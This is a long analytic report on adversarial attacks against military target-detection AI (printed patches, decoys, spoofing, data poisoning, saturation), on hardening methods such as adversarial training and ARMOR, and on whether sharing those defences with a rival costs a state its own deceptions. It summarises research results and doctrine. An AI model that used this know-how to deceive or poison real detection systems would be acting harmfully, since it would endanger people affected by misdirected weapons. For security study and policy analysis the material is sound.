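# Sharing adversarial robustness methods with a rival: what happens to one's own means of deceiving its military AI

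## The question and the terms it uses

Armed forces use machine learning to pick out vehicles, ships and aircraft in images and other sensor data, and they also prepare ways to make an opponent's systems misidentify such targets. Counter-AI means actions intended to mislead, degrade or disable an opponent's AI systems. Some methods are older than AI, such as decoys, which are false objects that give off the signature of a real target, and spoofing, which feeds a sensor or receiver false signals that pass as real. Others work only against learned software, such as a printed pattern that hides a truck from a detector but not from a person. Engineers are looking for ways to make AI harder to fool. Governments have some reason to share these methods with rivals, since a failure in a rival's AI system can cause an accident or a crisis that crosses borders. But methods that protect a rival's military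 AI from deception also make it harder for one's own forces to deceive.

Suppose a state prints a coloured pattern and fixes it to the roof of a truck. A rival state flies a drone over the road, and the drone's software marks every vehicle in the video except that truck. The rival then retrains the software with a method, obtained from the first state, that makes detectors resist printed patterns. On the next flight, the software marks the truck too. This report calls the state that hands over a robustness method the sharer and the state that receives it the rival.

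The story is invented, but researchers have carried out its technical part on ordinary cars. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, used a fixed civilian traffic-monitoring camera above a street. An off-the-shelf detector gave the cars an average confidence of 0.83, above the usual cut-off of 0.50 for reporting an object. A printed pattern on the roof reduced this to 0.01. After the detector was retrained with their method, confidence was 0.75 with the pattern still in place. In a separate test on drone footage of a car park, the same method raised confidence under attack from 0.04 to 0.73.

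### How a detector comes to miss a truck

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels holds about 1.2 million of them. A detector uses a long series of calculations to turn those numbers into a list of boxes, each with a label ("car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box whose score falls below the cut-off, here 0.50. An attacker can therefore hide a truck by pushing its score below 0.50, without making the detector mistake it for something else, such as a tree.

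The arithmetic depends on adjustable constants called weights. The main detector that Wang and colleagues used has over 60 million of them. A training program sets the weights using a collection of images that people have labeled. It measures how far the detector's output $f(x)$ for each image $x$ lies from the correct label $y$. This measure is called the loss, $L(f(x), y)$, and the program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower it.

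An attacker can run the same machinery the other way. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker searches for a change $\delta$ to the image that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to } \delta \in \Delta$$

The change $\delta$ is an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input computed to make a model err. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker can make. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the whole picture with one of an empty field. Much of the research lets $\Delta$ include changes to every pixel, each too small for a person to notice. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one area, which an attacker can print and fix to an object. The colours in that area can change as much as the printer allows, so the patch is plainly visible.

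Some arithmetic shows why either sort of change can work. Suppose a simplified detector's score is a weighted sum of the 1.2 million numbers, each between 0 and 1, with weights that are all 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. If every number changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If every number instead goes up by 0.01 where its weight is positive and down by 0.01 where its weight is negative, the effects all add up and the score moves by about 12. A patch over one per cent of the picture that shifts each number there by half its range in the harmful direction moves the score by about 6. A real detector is not a plain sum, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that neural networks behave enough like one for this to be a main cause of their vulnerability.

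Researchers do not agree that near-linearity is the whole cause of adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the competing accounts. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued that near-linearity did not sufficiently explain them, and that the boundary a model draws between classes tilts so that it passes very close to ordinary images in directions where those images hardly vary. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attributed them to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot perceive. An attacker who alters those patterns changes the model's answer while the picture looks the same. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial inputs that this account does not cover, because they work without adding or removing any such feature.

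Because there is no settled theory of why AI models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, nobody can derive a cure from first principles, and a state that shares a robustness method is mostly sharing something that has worked in tests so far. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes most defences this way and notes that many have failed against stronger attacks.

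### What the attacker may do and know

A camera will see a printed patch from various heights and angles, in sun and in shade. The attacker therefore optimises the pattern over many simulated sizes, rotations and lighting conditions, and penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce and fine detail that would blur at a distance. Wang and colleagues generated their patches this way. They allowed the attacker one pattern, placed on the attacker's own car and made in advance without access to the test images.

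Stated limits like these, on what an attacker knows and may change, make up a threat model. Robustness here means how well a system keeps working when an opponent deliberately disturbs its inputs. Any claim about robustness depends on a threat model, because a detector can be robust to roof patches but fail against a camouflage net. The claim that a rival's detector is now robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which attacks the detector can withstand.

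The attacker's knowledge is the part of the threat model that matters most between states. An army can seldom inspect the software in a rival's drone, but it can train its own detector, compute a patch that defeats it, and use that patch in the field. This is a transfer attack, one built on a substitute model and used against another that the attacker cannot inspect. It often succeeds because models with different designs and training data tend to share weaknesses. In the street experiment, the attacker worked from a pre-trained model of the kind that developers often publish. The study also assumed, for simplicity, that the attacker and defender had the same training images, which an army at war could not count on.

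An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. Some papers, including Wang and colleagues', call it "defence-aware". In their version, the attacker had the retrained model as well as the method behind it, and the attack did more damage than the transfer attack. A sharer would normally know less. It would know which method the rival had received, perhaps in more detail than the rival did, but not the weights from the rival's own training run.

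### What the defender can change

Hardening is any change to a system that raises its robustness. The rival in the story hardened its detector by retraining it. It could instead have put a filter in front of the detector to look for patches and blank them out, or used abstention, where the system refuses to make a decision when an input looks suspect.

The best-known form of hardening is adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it so that it learns to resist them. At each step, the program searches for the worst permitted $\delta$ and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered image. This needs a great deal of data and computing. The street camera had supplied only 780 training images, and when Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on them, the results were unstable and poor. Their own method needs less data and computing. It blacks out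 everything in the training images except the cars, pastes patches of random pixels onto the cars, and in a last phase brings back the full images so that the detector does not start reporting bits of background as vehicles. The method requires no secret or large computer, but a rival that receives it still has to collect labelled pictures from the place where its detector will work.

Vassilev and colleagues report that hardening a model by adversarial training usually lowers its clean performance, which is how well it does on inputs nobody has tampered with. On clean street images, the hardened detector scored 0.92 against 0.96 for one with ordinary retraining, a difference that hardly matters with a cut-off of 0.50. On motion-blurred images it scored 0.65 against 0.95, which matters more for a drone because its movement can blur its images. So a rival might receive a hardening method, test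 it, and reasonably decide not to use it.

All of these attacks take place after training. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, before or during training, so that the model errs later. Retraining a model against roof patches gives no reason to expect that it will be protected from poisoning.

### What a state might hand over

"Sharing robustness" can mean handing over training methods, testing methods or facts about particular systems. Training methods include the procedure with the blacked-out backgrounds. Testing methods measure how easily a system fails, and include software that generates patches, a standard threat model, a scoring rule and a routine for building adaptive attacks. Facts about particular systems include the weights of the detector on a given drone, its cut-off, the images it was trained on and a list of the patterns that still fool it.

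Facts about the sharer's own detectors would let the rival build attacks on them, and states already guard such facts as secrets. This report covers training and testing methods because they apply to any detector, look harmless, and are what scientists and diplomats might propose to exchange. Sharing them can still reveal secrets. For example, a test suite whose images all show one type of armoured vehicle in snow reveals something about the sharer's plans.

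The sharer loses something by sharing a method only if several conditions all hold. The rival must not already have the method or be about to get it, and it must adopt the method and apply it with its own data. The hardened system must then resist a deception that the sharer intended to use and cannot replace with an equally good one. The loss is no larger than the value of that deception.

### Where the question comes from

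The worry that sharing safety technology could help a rival is older than AI. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation, treats that episode as a model for AI but explains why sharing AI safety technology is harder. Many safety technologies are dual use. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train it to do so. Sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could also help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", because people put AI to more serious uses, including military ones, when it is more trustworthy. RAND adds that the United States refused to give Pakistan the nuclear locks for a similar reason,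 because policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them.

RAND also considers the counterargument that China's skilled researchers will probably find most of the same techniques eventually, so withholding them only causes delay. It replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. It concludes that the safer course may be to limit cooperation to non-technical topics such as risk management and incident reporting.

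RAND is mostly concerned that sharing could make a competitor stronger or more reckless. It does not discuss the sharer's own means of deceiving that competitor. The nuclear precedent is a poor guide here, because a lock on a Soviet warhead did not weaken any American weapon, whereas a hardened detector on a rival's drone deprives the sharer of the use of the patch.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists four risks of cooperating on AI safety. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, advance the rival's strategic capabilities relative to one's own, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues weigh these risks for verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluation,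 and judge the first two easier to cooperate on.

The paper does not assess robustness research as a separate area, and it says that its list of areas is not complete. All four risks could apply to robustness research. The relative gain to the rival is the closest to the present question, but it does not fit exactly. A hardened detector may be no better than before at finding trucks that carry no patch, and in that case the rival gains only when somebody tries to deceive it. The closest area in the paper to testing methods is evaluation, which it puts among the harder areas, partly because a good measure of a dangerous capability also helps anyone who wants to build it.

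Governments have since moved towards exchanges of this general kind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He was not talking about target detectors on drones, but methods for testing one kind of model can carry over to another, and governments that exchange testing methods have to decide which ones to withhold.

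There are three possible answers, and the right one may differ from one deception to another. The first, pessimistic answer is that the sharer's forces lose deceptions they had planned to rely on, because hardening works and the rival would not have had it soon otherwise. The second is that the sharer loses little, because the methods are already public, some of them in tools that the United States released. The third is that some deceptions are better lost. If a deception might cause a rival's weapon to fire on the wrong target, or its warning system to report an attack that is not happening, the sharer may be safer once the deception stops working.

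## How armed forces deceive an opponent's AI and how well it works

A state that shares robustness methods can lose only deceptions that it might have used and that would have worked. The truck with the printed roof may be one. Armies have others, most of them older, and the evidence for them ranges from use in battle to a few lines of doctrine.

Military writers usually define deception by what it makes an enemy commander do. In *The Future of Deception in War*, a study of the war in Ukraine for the think tank New America, Ryan and Singer (2025) distinguish deception that leaves the commander unsure what to believe from deception that makes him confident of something false. In US doctrine, as they summarise it, the enemy's reconnaissance system is normally just a channel to the decision-maker. An experiment that lowers a detector's score therefore measures only an early step in a deception,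 which succeeds if somebody then holds fire, shoots at the wrong place or sends troops the wrong way.

Six options recur in doctrine and research.

| Option | What it acts on | What the deceiver has to know | Effect when it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical decoys | The scene in front of the sensor | What real targets look like to the rival's sensors | The rival reports and attacks targets that do not exist |
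| Altered signatures | The look, heat or radar echo of a real target | Which sensors the rival uses | The rival misses the target or takes it for another type |
| Adversarial patches | The learned weights of a detector, through its camera | The detector itself or a good substitute, and the likely distance and angle of view | The target's score falls below the cut-off |
| Spoofed signals | Radar and radio receivers | The signals the receiver expects, and often where it is | False objects or messages appear in the rival's data |
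| Poisoned data | Training data or incoming feeds | Where the rival gets its data | The model makes errors later, perhaps only in certain cases |
| Saturation | Processors, communication links and human reviewers | Roughly how much the system can handle | Delays, lost data and distrust of the system |

Adversarial patches depend more than other methods of deception on knowledge of the rival's model. A good decoy gun works without that knowledge because it also looks like a gun to a person.

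### Chinese doctrine

China's armed forces have published a plan that covers most of this list. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, November 2025) describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that divides an opponent's AI into data, algorithms and computing power. PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), presented the scheme in May 2025 and argued that attacking all three at once is the most reliable approach.

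Attacks on data include feeding the opponent junk or corrupted examples, and using coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of a different one, and even its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to confuse a model or send it on fruitless searches, and PLA analysts also include manoeuvres that break the patterns it has learned to expect. Attacks on computing power can be "hard-kill", meaning physical or cyber strikes on data centres and links, or "soft-kill", meaning electromagnetic noise that floods the battlefield to tie up scarce processing capacity. Robustness methods don't protect a data centre from a missile, so sharing them would not weaken hard-kill attacks.

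The article describes plans, products and training, but gives no measurements of how well any of it works against a real AI system. The companies it names sell camouflage that covers radar, infrared and visible light, inflatable full-size copies of radar vehicles with moving parts, and equipment that generates false radar targets. China would therefore risk weakening its own deceptions if it gave robustness methods to the United States. The PLA also practises countering deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added fake targets to its drills so that pilots had to sort them from real ones, and in a 2024 study Chinese researchers worked on underwater drones that ignore acoustic decoys.

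Interest in counter-AI extends beyond the great powers. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, urges Australia to specialise in undermining other countries' military AI because it can't match their spending on development. The essay reports no tests of the concepts it proposes.

### The Zhurihe exercise

Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert. TWZ's *China's Largest Base Has Replicas Of Taiwan's Presidential Building, Eiffel Tower* describes Zhurihe as the country's largest training base, with its own units to play the enemy. In the exercise, the Blue Force fired heavily on the Red Force's artillery at night, and battery after battery appeared to be destroyed. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, exercise control stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

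Red's commander said he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins" that reproduced the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as real. When Blue fired at them, it also revealed the positions of its own guns. The colours are the reverse of Western usage, so Red was the home side and Blue stood in for a foreign army. T2COM (2026), the US Army's training command, notes that China calls the enemy force Blue because the PLA descends from the Red Army.

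The exercise relied on decoys, and the account mentions no pattern computed to defeat a particular model. It is also unclear how much of the error was the software's, since a person looking at the same sensor picture might have fired too. The account is a commander's explanation of his own success in an exercise where umpires decided the losses. Defense One gives no date for the exercise and names no Chinese publication as the source, so the figure of more than half comes only from this account.

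### Ukraine

Evidence from the war in Ukraine, which ought to be the best source, is scarcer than the war's length would suggest. Ryan and Singer note that only a handful of the tens of thousands of open-source reports on the war's lessons deal with deception. It is hard to find reliable figures for how much fire decoys have drawn or how often camouflage has defeated recognition software, and both armies have good reason to keep such figures secret.

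Ryan and Singer describe one operation in some detail. In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines. The speakers played recordings of Ukrainian voices to make the Russians think soldiers were there. Dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles, with armed drones overhead, then attacked somewhere else and took a section of trench without any soldier crossing the line. The Russians had never faced an attack of this form, so it is impossible to tell how much the voices contributed to the surprise. The recordings were also meant to deceive soldiers, and the account gives no sign that software was analyzing the sound.

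Camouflage is also in everyday use. A photograph in the same study shows Ukrainian artillery firing from under netting. Armies hung nets over guns long before machines could recognise guns, and their use doesn't show whether they defeat a drone's detector. So the war gives firm evidence that armies still rely on decoys and camouflage, but only weak evidence of how well these work against AI.

Ryan and Singer, as well as Defense One, warn of a "deception gap", meaning that Western forces practise deception less than Russia and China do. If they are right, a Western country that shares robustness methods has fewer well-rehearsed deceptions to lose today than its rival, although it may want to develop more.

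### Spoofed signals and altered radar echoes

Much of the measured evidence on signals comes from *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues. They imagined an American force searching for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, and asked how the enemy could hide it.

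Imaging radar here means synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes it collects while it moves. An enemy with suitable emitters can add noise or false information anywhere in that picture, but it has to track the radar very accurately. The added signals fool human analysts and AI equally, because they exploit the way the radar works. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an enemy able to do this would have no reason to limit itself to noise that fools only AI. They left the question of how well such emitters work to a specialised study.

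They did test a cheaper method in simulation, using corner reflectors, which are pieces of metal that return a strong echo and show up as bright spots. With reflectors on the vehicles, the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and correctly naming objects, fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, and retraining the detector brought the score back to 56. Even before retraining, the method has a drawback for someone who wants to hide, because a bright spot in a radar image attracts attention and an analyst could send a camera to look.

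For intercepted speech, Zhang and colleagues compared a computed attack with crude changes to the recording, using software that identified which of 100 Mandarin speakers was talking. The software was right 82 per cent of the time on untouched recordings and 70 per cent under the computed attack. Added static reduced its accuracy to 56 per cent, and a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because other researchers had designed the computed attack to defeat transcription, not speaker identification. A more basic problem was that the attack stopped working once the sound had to travel through the air. Newer attacks have worked over the air, with success rates of 70 to 100 per cent, though mostly in quiet laboratories with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

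### Poisoned data and saturation

The PLA's lists include poisoning in the form of data pollution and the insertion of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model err. An attacker could plant bad training examples by breaking into a network, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker already inside could do more destructive things than alter a few pixels. In principle, poisoning can also work without intrusion. If a rival trains its models on its own reconnaissance footage, its opponent can corrupt that data by putting misleading objects, such as false vehicles, in front of the cameras. Defense One reports this part of the doctrine but cites no case in which it worked.

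Saturation needs the least knowledge of the model. An opponent can jam links, fill the spectrum with false signals or put out so many decoys that the system reports more targets than anyone can check. In a scenario from Zhang and colleagues, people review every positive detection, and false alarms take up their time until the force has to ignore the AI altogether. Saturation can therefore succeed even when the software is right about most objects. Zhang and colleagues also note a risk to the deceiver, since each decoy the rival discovers becomes a training example.

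### Printed patches over cars

Researchers have measured printed patches more precisely than any other option, and the results depend heavily on whether the test takes place on a computer or outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), a study from Incheon National University in South Korea, tested patches against YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, which was used to find cars in aerial images. The attacker had complete knowledge of the model (white-box access), which an army would seldom have, so the study estimates the most such patches could do.

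Woo and Lee compared a patch on the roof with strips laid on the ground around three sides of the car. In the digital tests, software pasted the patterns into photographs. The strips reduced the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains any object at all, by 85.51 per cent on average, compared with 72.59 per cent for the roof patch and 20.65 per cent for strips with random patterns. The roof patch did slightly better on average precision, which measures whether the detector finds the cars. It lowered average precision from 56.22 per cent to 5.98, while the strips lowered it to 7.46.

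The roof patch was clearly better outdoors. It moves with the car, whereas Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground work only when they line up with the car, and that shadows, small placement errors or a change in the camera's angle spoil the alignment.

The outdoor results use a different measure, because nobody can film the same car at the same moment with and without a patch. The objectness score ratio compares averages over two sets of video frames:

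$$\text{score ratio} = \frac{\text{average score in frames with the patch}}{\text{average score in frames without it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and a lower ratio means a stronger attack. On a street, roof patches gave ratios from 0.197 to 0.343, cutting the car's average score to between about a fifth and a third of its usual level. The share of frames in which the car vanished also depends on its usual score and the cut-off, so the ratio doesn't measure that share. A car that usually scores 0.90 would average between 0.18 and 0.31 at these ratios, well below a cut-off of 0.50.

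The strips gave ratios of 0.429 and 0.748 on the same street. In a car park, roof patches on three cars gave 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. At a ratio of 0.746, a car that usually scores 0.90 would average 0.67, and the detector would normally still report it. The range of 0.197 to 0.343 that Woo and Lee quote in their summary comes only from the street tests.

These outdoor results are also older than Woo and Lee's paper. Woo and Lee describe the filming as part of their own study, but credit the table of results to Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. The ratios and the total numbers of video frames match exactly. The two papers therefore report the same outdoor experiment, in which three cars were filmed from the tenth floor of a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The street scene had 780 training images,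 the same number as the street experiment by Wang and colleagues, who may have used the same footage.

In Du and colleagues' digital test of the car park, a random pattern cut scores by 51 per cent and the computed pattern cut them by 88 per cent. They didn't film a car with a random pattern on its roof, so part of the outdoor effect may come simply from covering the roof.

### RAND's doubt and the newer tests

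Zhang and colleagues found patches less effective than Du and colleagues did. They drove a Jeep around a remote site with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. The attacker again had full knowledge of the detectors. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero for all three detectors. Outdoors, they disrupted the detectors only at low altitude, for example by making one Jeep register as two objects. Above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working.

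The study extrapolated from this to a more realistic mission, with an aircraft at 25,000 feet about 250 kilometres away. A patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out hiding anything that moves. Video makes hiding harder still. If a patch defeats the detector in 99 per cent of frames, a system using a camera that takes 30 frames a second still detects the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. A printed patch also has no effect on radar or intercepted radio traffic. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less of a risk to the US military than academic work implies, and that older methods are often cheaper and better. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has said that nobody has shown attacks on AI in operational settings.

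Distance and printing weakened the attacks far more than the rival's secrecy about its model did. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of secrecy in a separate digital experiment on tiny photographs, where the attacker could alter every pixel. A model's accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18 per cent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. They warn that such results vary from case to case.

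Each part of this argument has a weak point. The 100-foot limit applies to one camera and one set of patches, and Du and colleagues got strong effects from 40 and 60 metres. A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers in the image, so a sharper camera could make it work from farther away. The calculation about video assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. A patch that works from one angle will probably keep working while the angle stays the same, so the vehicle could disappear for much longer than 3.3 seconds. Combining sensors is a sound defence against a single printed patch, but researchers have begun to attack such combinations too. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), for example, targets detectors that use visible and infrared images together, though a printed pattern still cannot affect radar.

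The newest outdoor test weakly supports the doubt. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) restricted their patches to colours that a particular printer could produce and to a size that fits on a flat part of a vehicle. In one setting, a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across in the aerial image. They compared each patch with an ordinary object of the same size. In simulation, the computed pattern added at most 0.026 to the success rate against any of the four object detectors, so most of the apparent success came from having any object on the vehicle. The patches did better against some models that label an image pixel by pixel.

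Shrestha and colleagues then printed decals and tested them outdoors, and detected no transfer from the simulation. But the test was too small to rule out the success rate of 0.121 that the simulation had predicted, because it showed only that the true rate was probably below 0.133. The decals may therefore have worked about as well outdoors as in the simulation, where their success rate was already low.

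Other recent work improves the patterns without testing them under field conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) covers whole vehicles rather than roofs, but its real-world test used 1:24 scale model cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) produces patterns close to existing military camouflage and explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth. *VFACamou* (2026) designs clothing to hide people from drones and aims to make it inconspicuous to human observers as well. Computed patterns are often easy for people to see, so a soldier whose suit defeats the software may be easier for the drone's operator to spot.

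The evidence so far supports the doubt for patches viewed from high altitude, but less firmly for small drones that fly as low as the one Du and colleagues used. The doubt doesn't apply to decoys, because Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding and left false targets for later work. They also could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked, which is a reason to discount digital success rates from any single paper.

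### Which options have evidence from the field

Decoys have the strongest record. Ukrainian forces used false voices in battle at Lyptsi, the PLA used false guns in a large exercise, and companies sell inflatable vehicles. Camouflage and other changes to a target's signature have the next strongest record. They are used daily in Ukraine, but their performance against software there has not been measured. Both methods target people as much as machines, so a deception that fails to fool one may still fool the other.

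Armed forces have long experience of using spoofing and jamming to deceive receivers and their operators. Zhang and colleagues describe the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever adapted faster. This experience is weak evidence of how well such methods work against AI, and there is no documented test of the PLA's idea of exhausting an AI system's processors.

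Adversarial patches rank below all of these for field use, although their effects have been measured precisely. They have worked outdoors on a few civilian cars, in experiments where the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector, and no source here records an army using one in combat. Poisoned data ranks last, since it appears in doctrine but has no known military case. But a successful poisoning would probably stay secret, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against it than it would be against decoys.

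## What robustness training does to each kind of deception

Most published work on hardening detectors concerns adversarial patches, and the stronger defences build on adversarial training. Because of how that training works, a detector that resists a printed pattern may still classify a rubber gun as a real one.

### Adversarial training and its formula

The training program looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

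$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The part in brackets is the attacker's search for the most harmful permitted change $\delta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. The solution is the set of weights that does best on average when an attacker has altered every image as harmfully as the limits $\Delta$ allow.

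No computer can solve this exactly for a large model, so the program alternates between two steps. In the inner step, it holds the weights fixed and searches for a harmful $\delta$. It works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, shifts the pixel a little in that direction, trims any change that falls outside $\Delta$, and repeats this perhaps ten times. In the outer step, it keeps the altered picture and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it. It then repeats both steps on new pictures, because a change that fooled the old weights may not be the worst one for the new weights. With ten inner rounds, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tsinghua University, Huawei and other Chinese institutions, used a known shortcut that takes both steps from the same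 calculation, which brings the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training.

The choice of $\Delta$ largely decides what the training achieves. Images outside $\Delta$ never enter the loss, so training doesn't directly adjust the weights to handle them correctly. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters on person detectors. They simulated three attacks: a patch on the body, clothing covered with a repeating pattern, and clothing with a camouflage-like pattern. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

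| Changes used in training | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint changes to the whole picture | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Full method | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The full method also cuts each training patch into 64 squares and keeps only the half that affects the loss most. Training on patches alone failed almost completely against patterned clothing, as the formula would predict. Other results fit the formula less well. Training on patches alone didn't help against patches, while training on faint changes that nobody could print onto a shirt helped against all three attacks. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the patches in one version of the method, the score against the repeating pattern fell from 50.8 to 24.6. They suspect that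 a large patch hides too much of the person for the model to learn from what remains.

Robustness training protects mainly against the changes allowed in training, with some protection against other changes that is hard to predict. The same training method also works unevenly across detectors. On DN-DETR, a detector with a different design, the full method scored 56.8 against the camouflage-like pattern but only 16.8 against the repeating one. A rival that receives the method would still have to test it on its own detector.

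Spillover can be large when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning on the spot. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector failed to report the person with a confidence above 0.50. A suit computed against an unhardened detector succeeded in 96 per cent of frames. The same suit succeeded in only 5 per cent against a detector hardened by training on faint changes alone, without any such clothing. A suit computed against the hardened detector itself succeeded in 77 per cent. An army that prepares its patterns on a substitute model, without the rival's weights, is closer to the 5 per cent case, so hardening could remove most of the effect.

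### ARMOR and what ordinary retraining already does

Li and colleagues trained on 118,000 labelled pictures. Few armies will have that many, at least from the place where their drones will fly. ARMOR, the method from the street experiment, is meant for defenders who have only a few hundred. Wang and colleagues trained on patches of random pixels instead of searching for the worst $\delta$, so ARMOR lowers the average loss over random patches rather than the loss on the most harmful one, and strictly speaking it is not adversarial training. The table gives the average confidence that the detector assigned to cars. "Ordinary retraining" means further training on local pictures with simulated weather effects and no defence against patches. An "informed" attacker computed the patch against the defended detector itself.

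| Test | No retraining | Ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Street, simulated patch | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, simulated patch, informed attacker | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street with simulated bad weather and patch | 0.23 | about 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Drone over car park, simulated patch | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
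| Drone over car park, simulated patch, informed attacker | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Much smaller detector, simulated patch | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Moving model cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving model cars, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The middle column matters to a state considering sharing such a method, because a rival can retrain a detector on its own pictures without help. In the street test, this alone raised confidence from 0.01 to 0.38, and the shared method accounts for the further rise to 0.75. In the drone test, ordinary retraining without ARMOR raised average confidence to 0.55, above the usual cut-off of 0.50.

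These figures are average scores, not hit rates, so an average of 0.75 doesn't mean that the detector finds three cars in four. The share it finds depends on how many individual scores stay above the cut-off, which depends in turn on how widely they spread around the average. In the printed-patch test, the standard deviation was 0.23 for ARMOR and 0.37 for ordinary retraining. If the scores followed a bell curve, which they can only roughly do between 0 and 1, ARMOR would miss about one patched car in seven, and ordinary retraining would still find more than a third of the patched cars.

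A rival could recover many of the patched cars with even less effort by lowering its detector's cut-off score. Average precision measures whether cars score higher than everything else in the pictures, wherever the cut-off lies. With ordinary retraining, it stayed at 0.99 out of 1 under the simulated patch and 0.95 under the informed attacker, although average confidence had dropped to 0.36 and 0.14. The patched cars scored low but still outranked nearly everything else. This inference rests on 63 test images from one fixed camera above one street. A drone over unfamiliar country would encounter many more objects that score 0.2 without being vehicles, so a lower cut-off would produce more false alarms there.

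Wang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time to measure the effect of each. Random patches raised confidence under the informed attacker from 0.14 to 0.25. Blacking out the backgrounds raised it to 0.59, but the detector reported so many false cars that average precision under that attack fell to 0.30. The last training phase, which brings back the full pictures, restored average precision to 0.97 with confidence at 0.62. The method also worked against a shape not used in training. With patterned strips around the car instead of a patch on the roof, ARMOR kept confidence at 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for the other defences.

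Wang and colleagues tested the informed attacker only in simulation. All the printed patches came from an attacker who knew nothing of the defence. When they varied the informed attack in five ways, ARMOR's average confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, with the strongest version pushing it just under the cut-off. All the targets were civilian cars or palm-sized models of them, so how well the method would work on an army truck at the edge of a wood is unknown.

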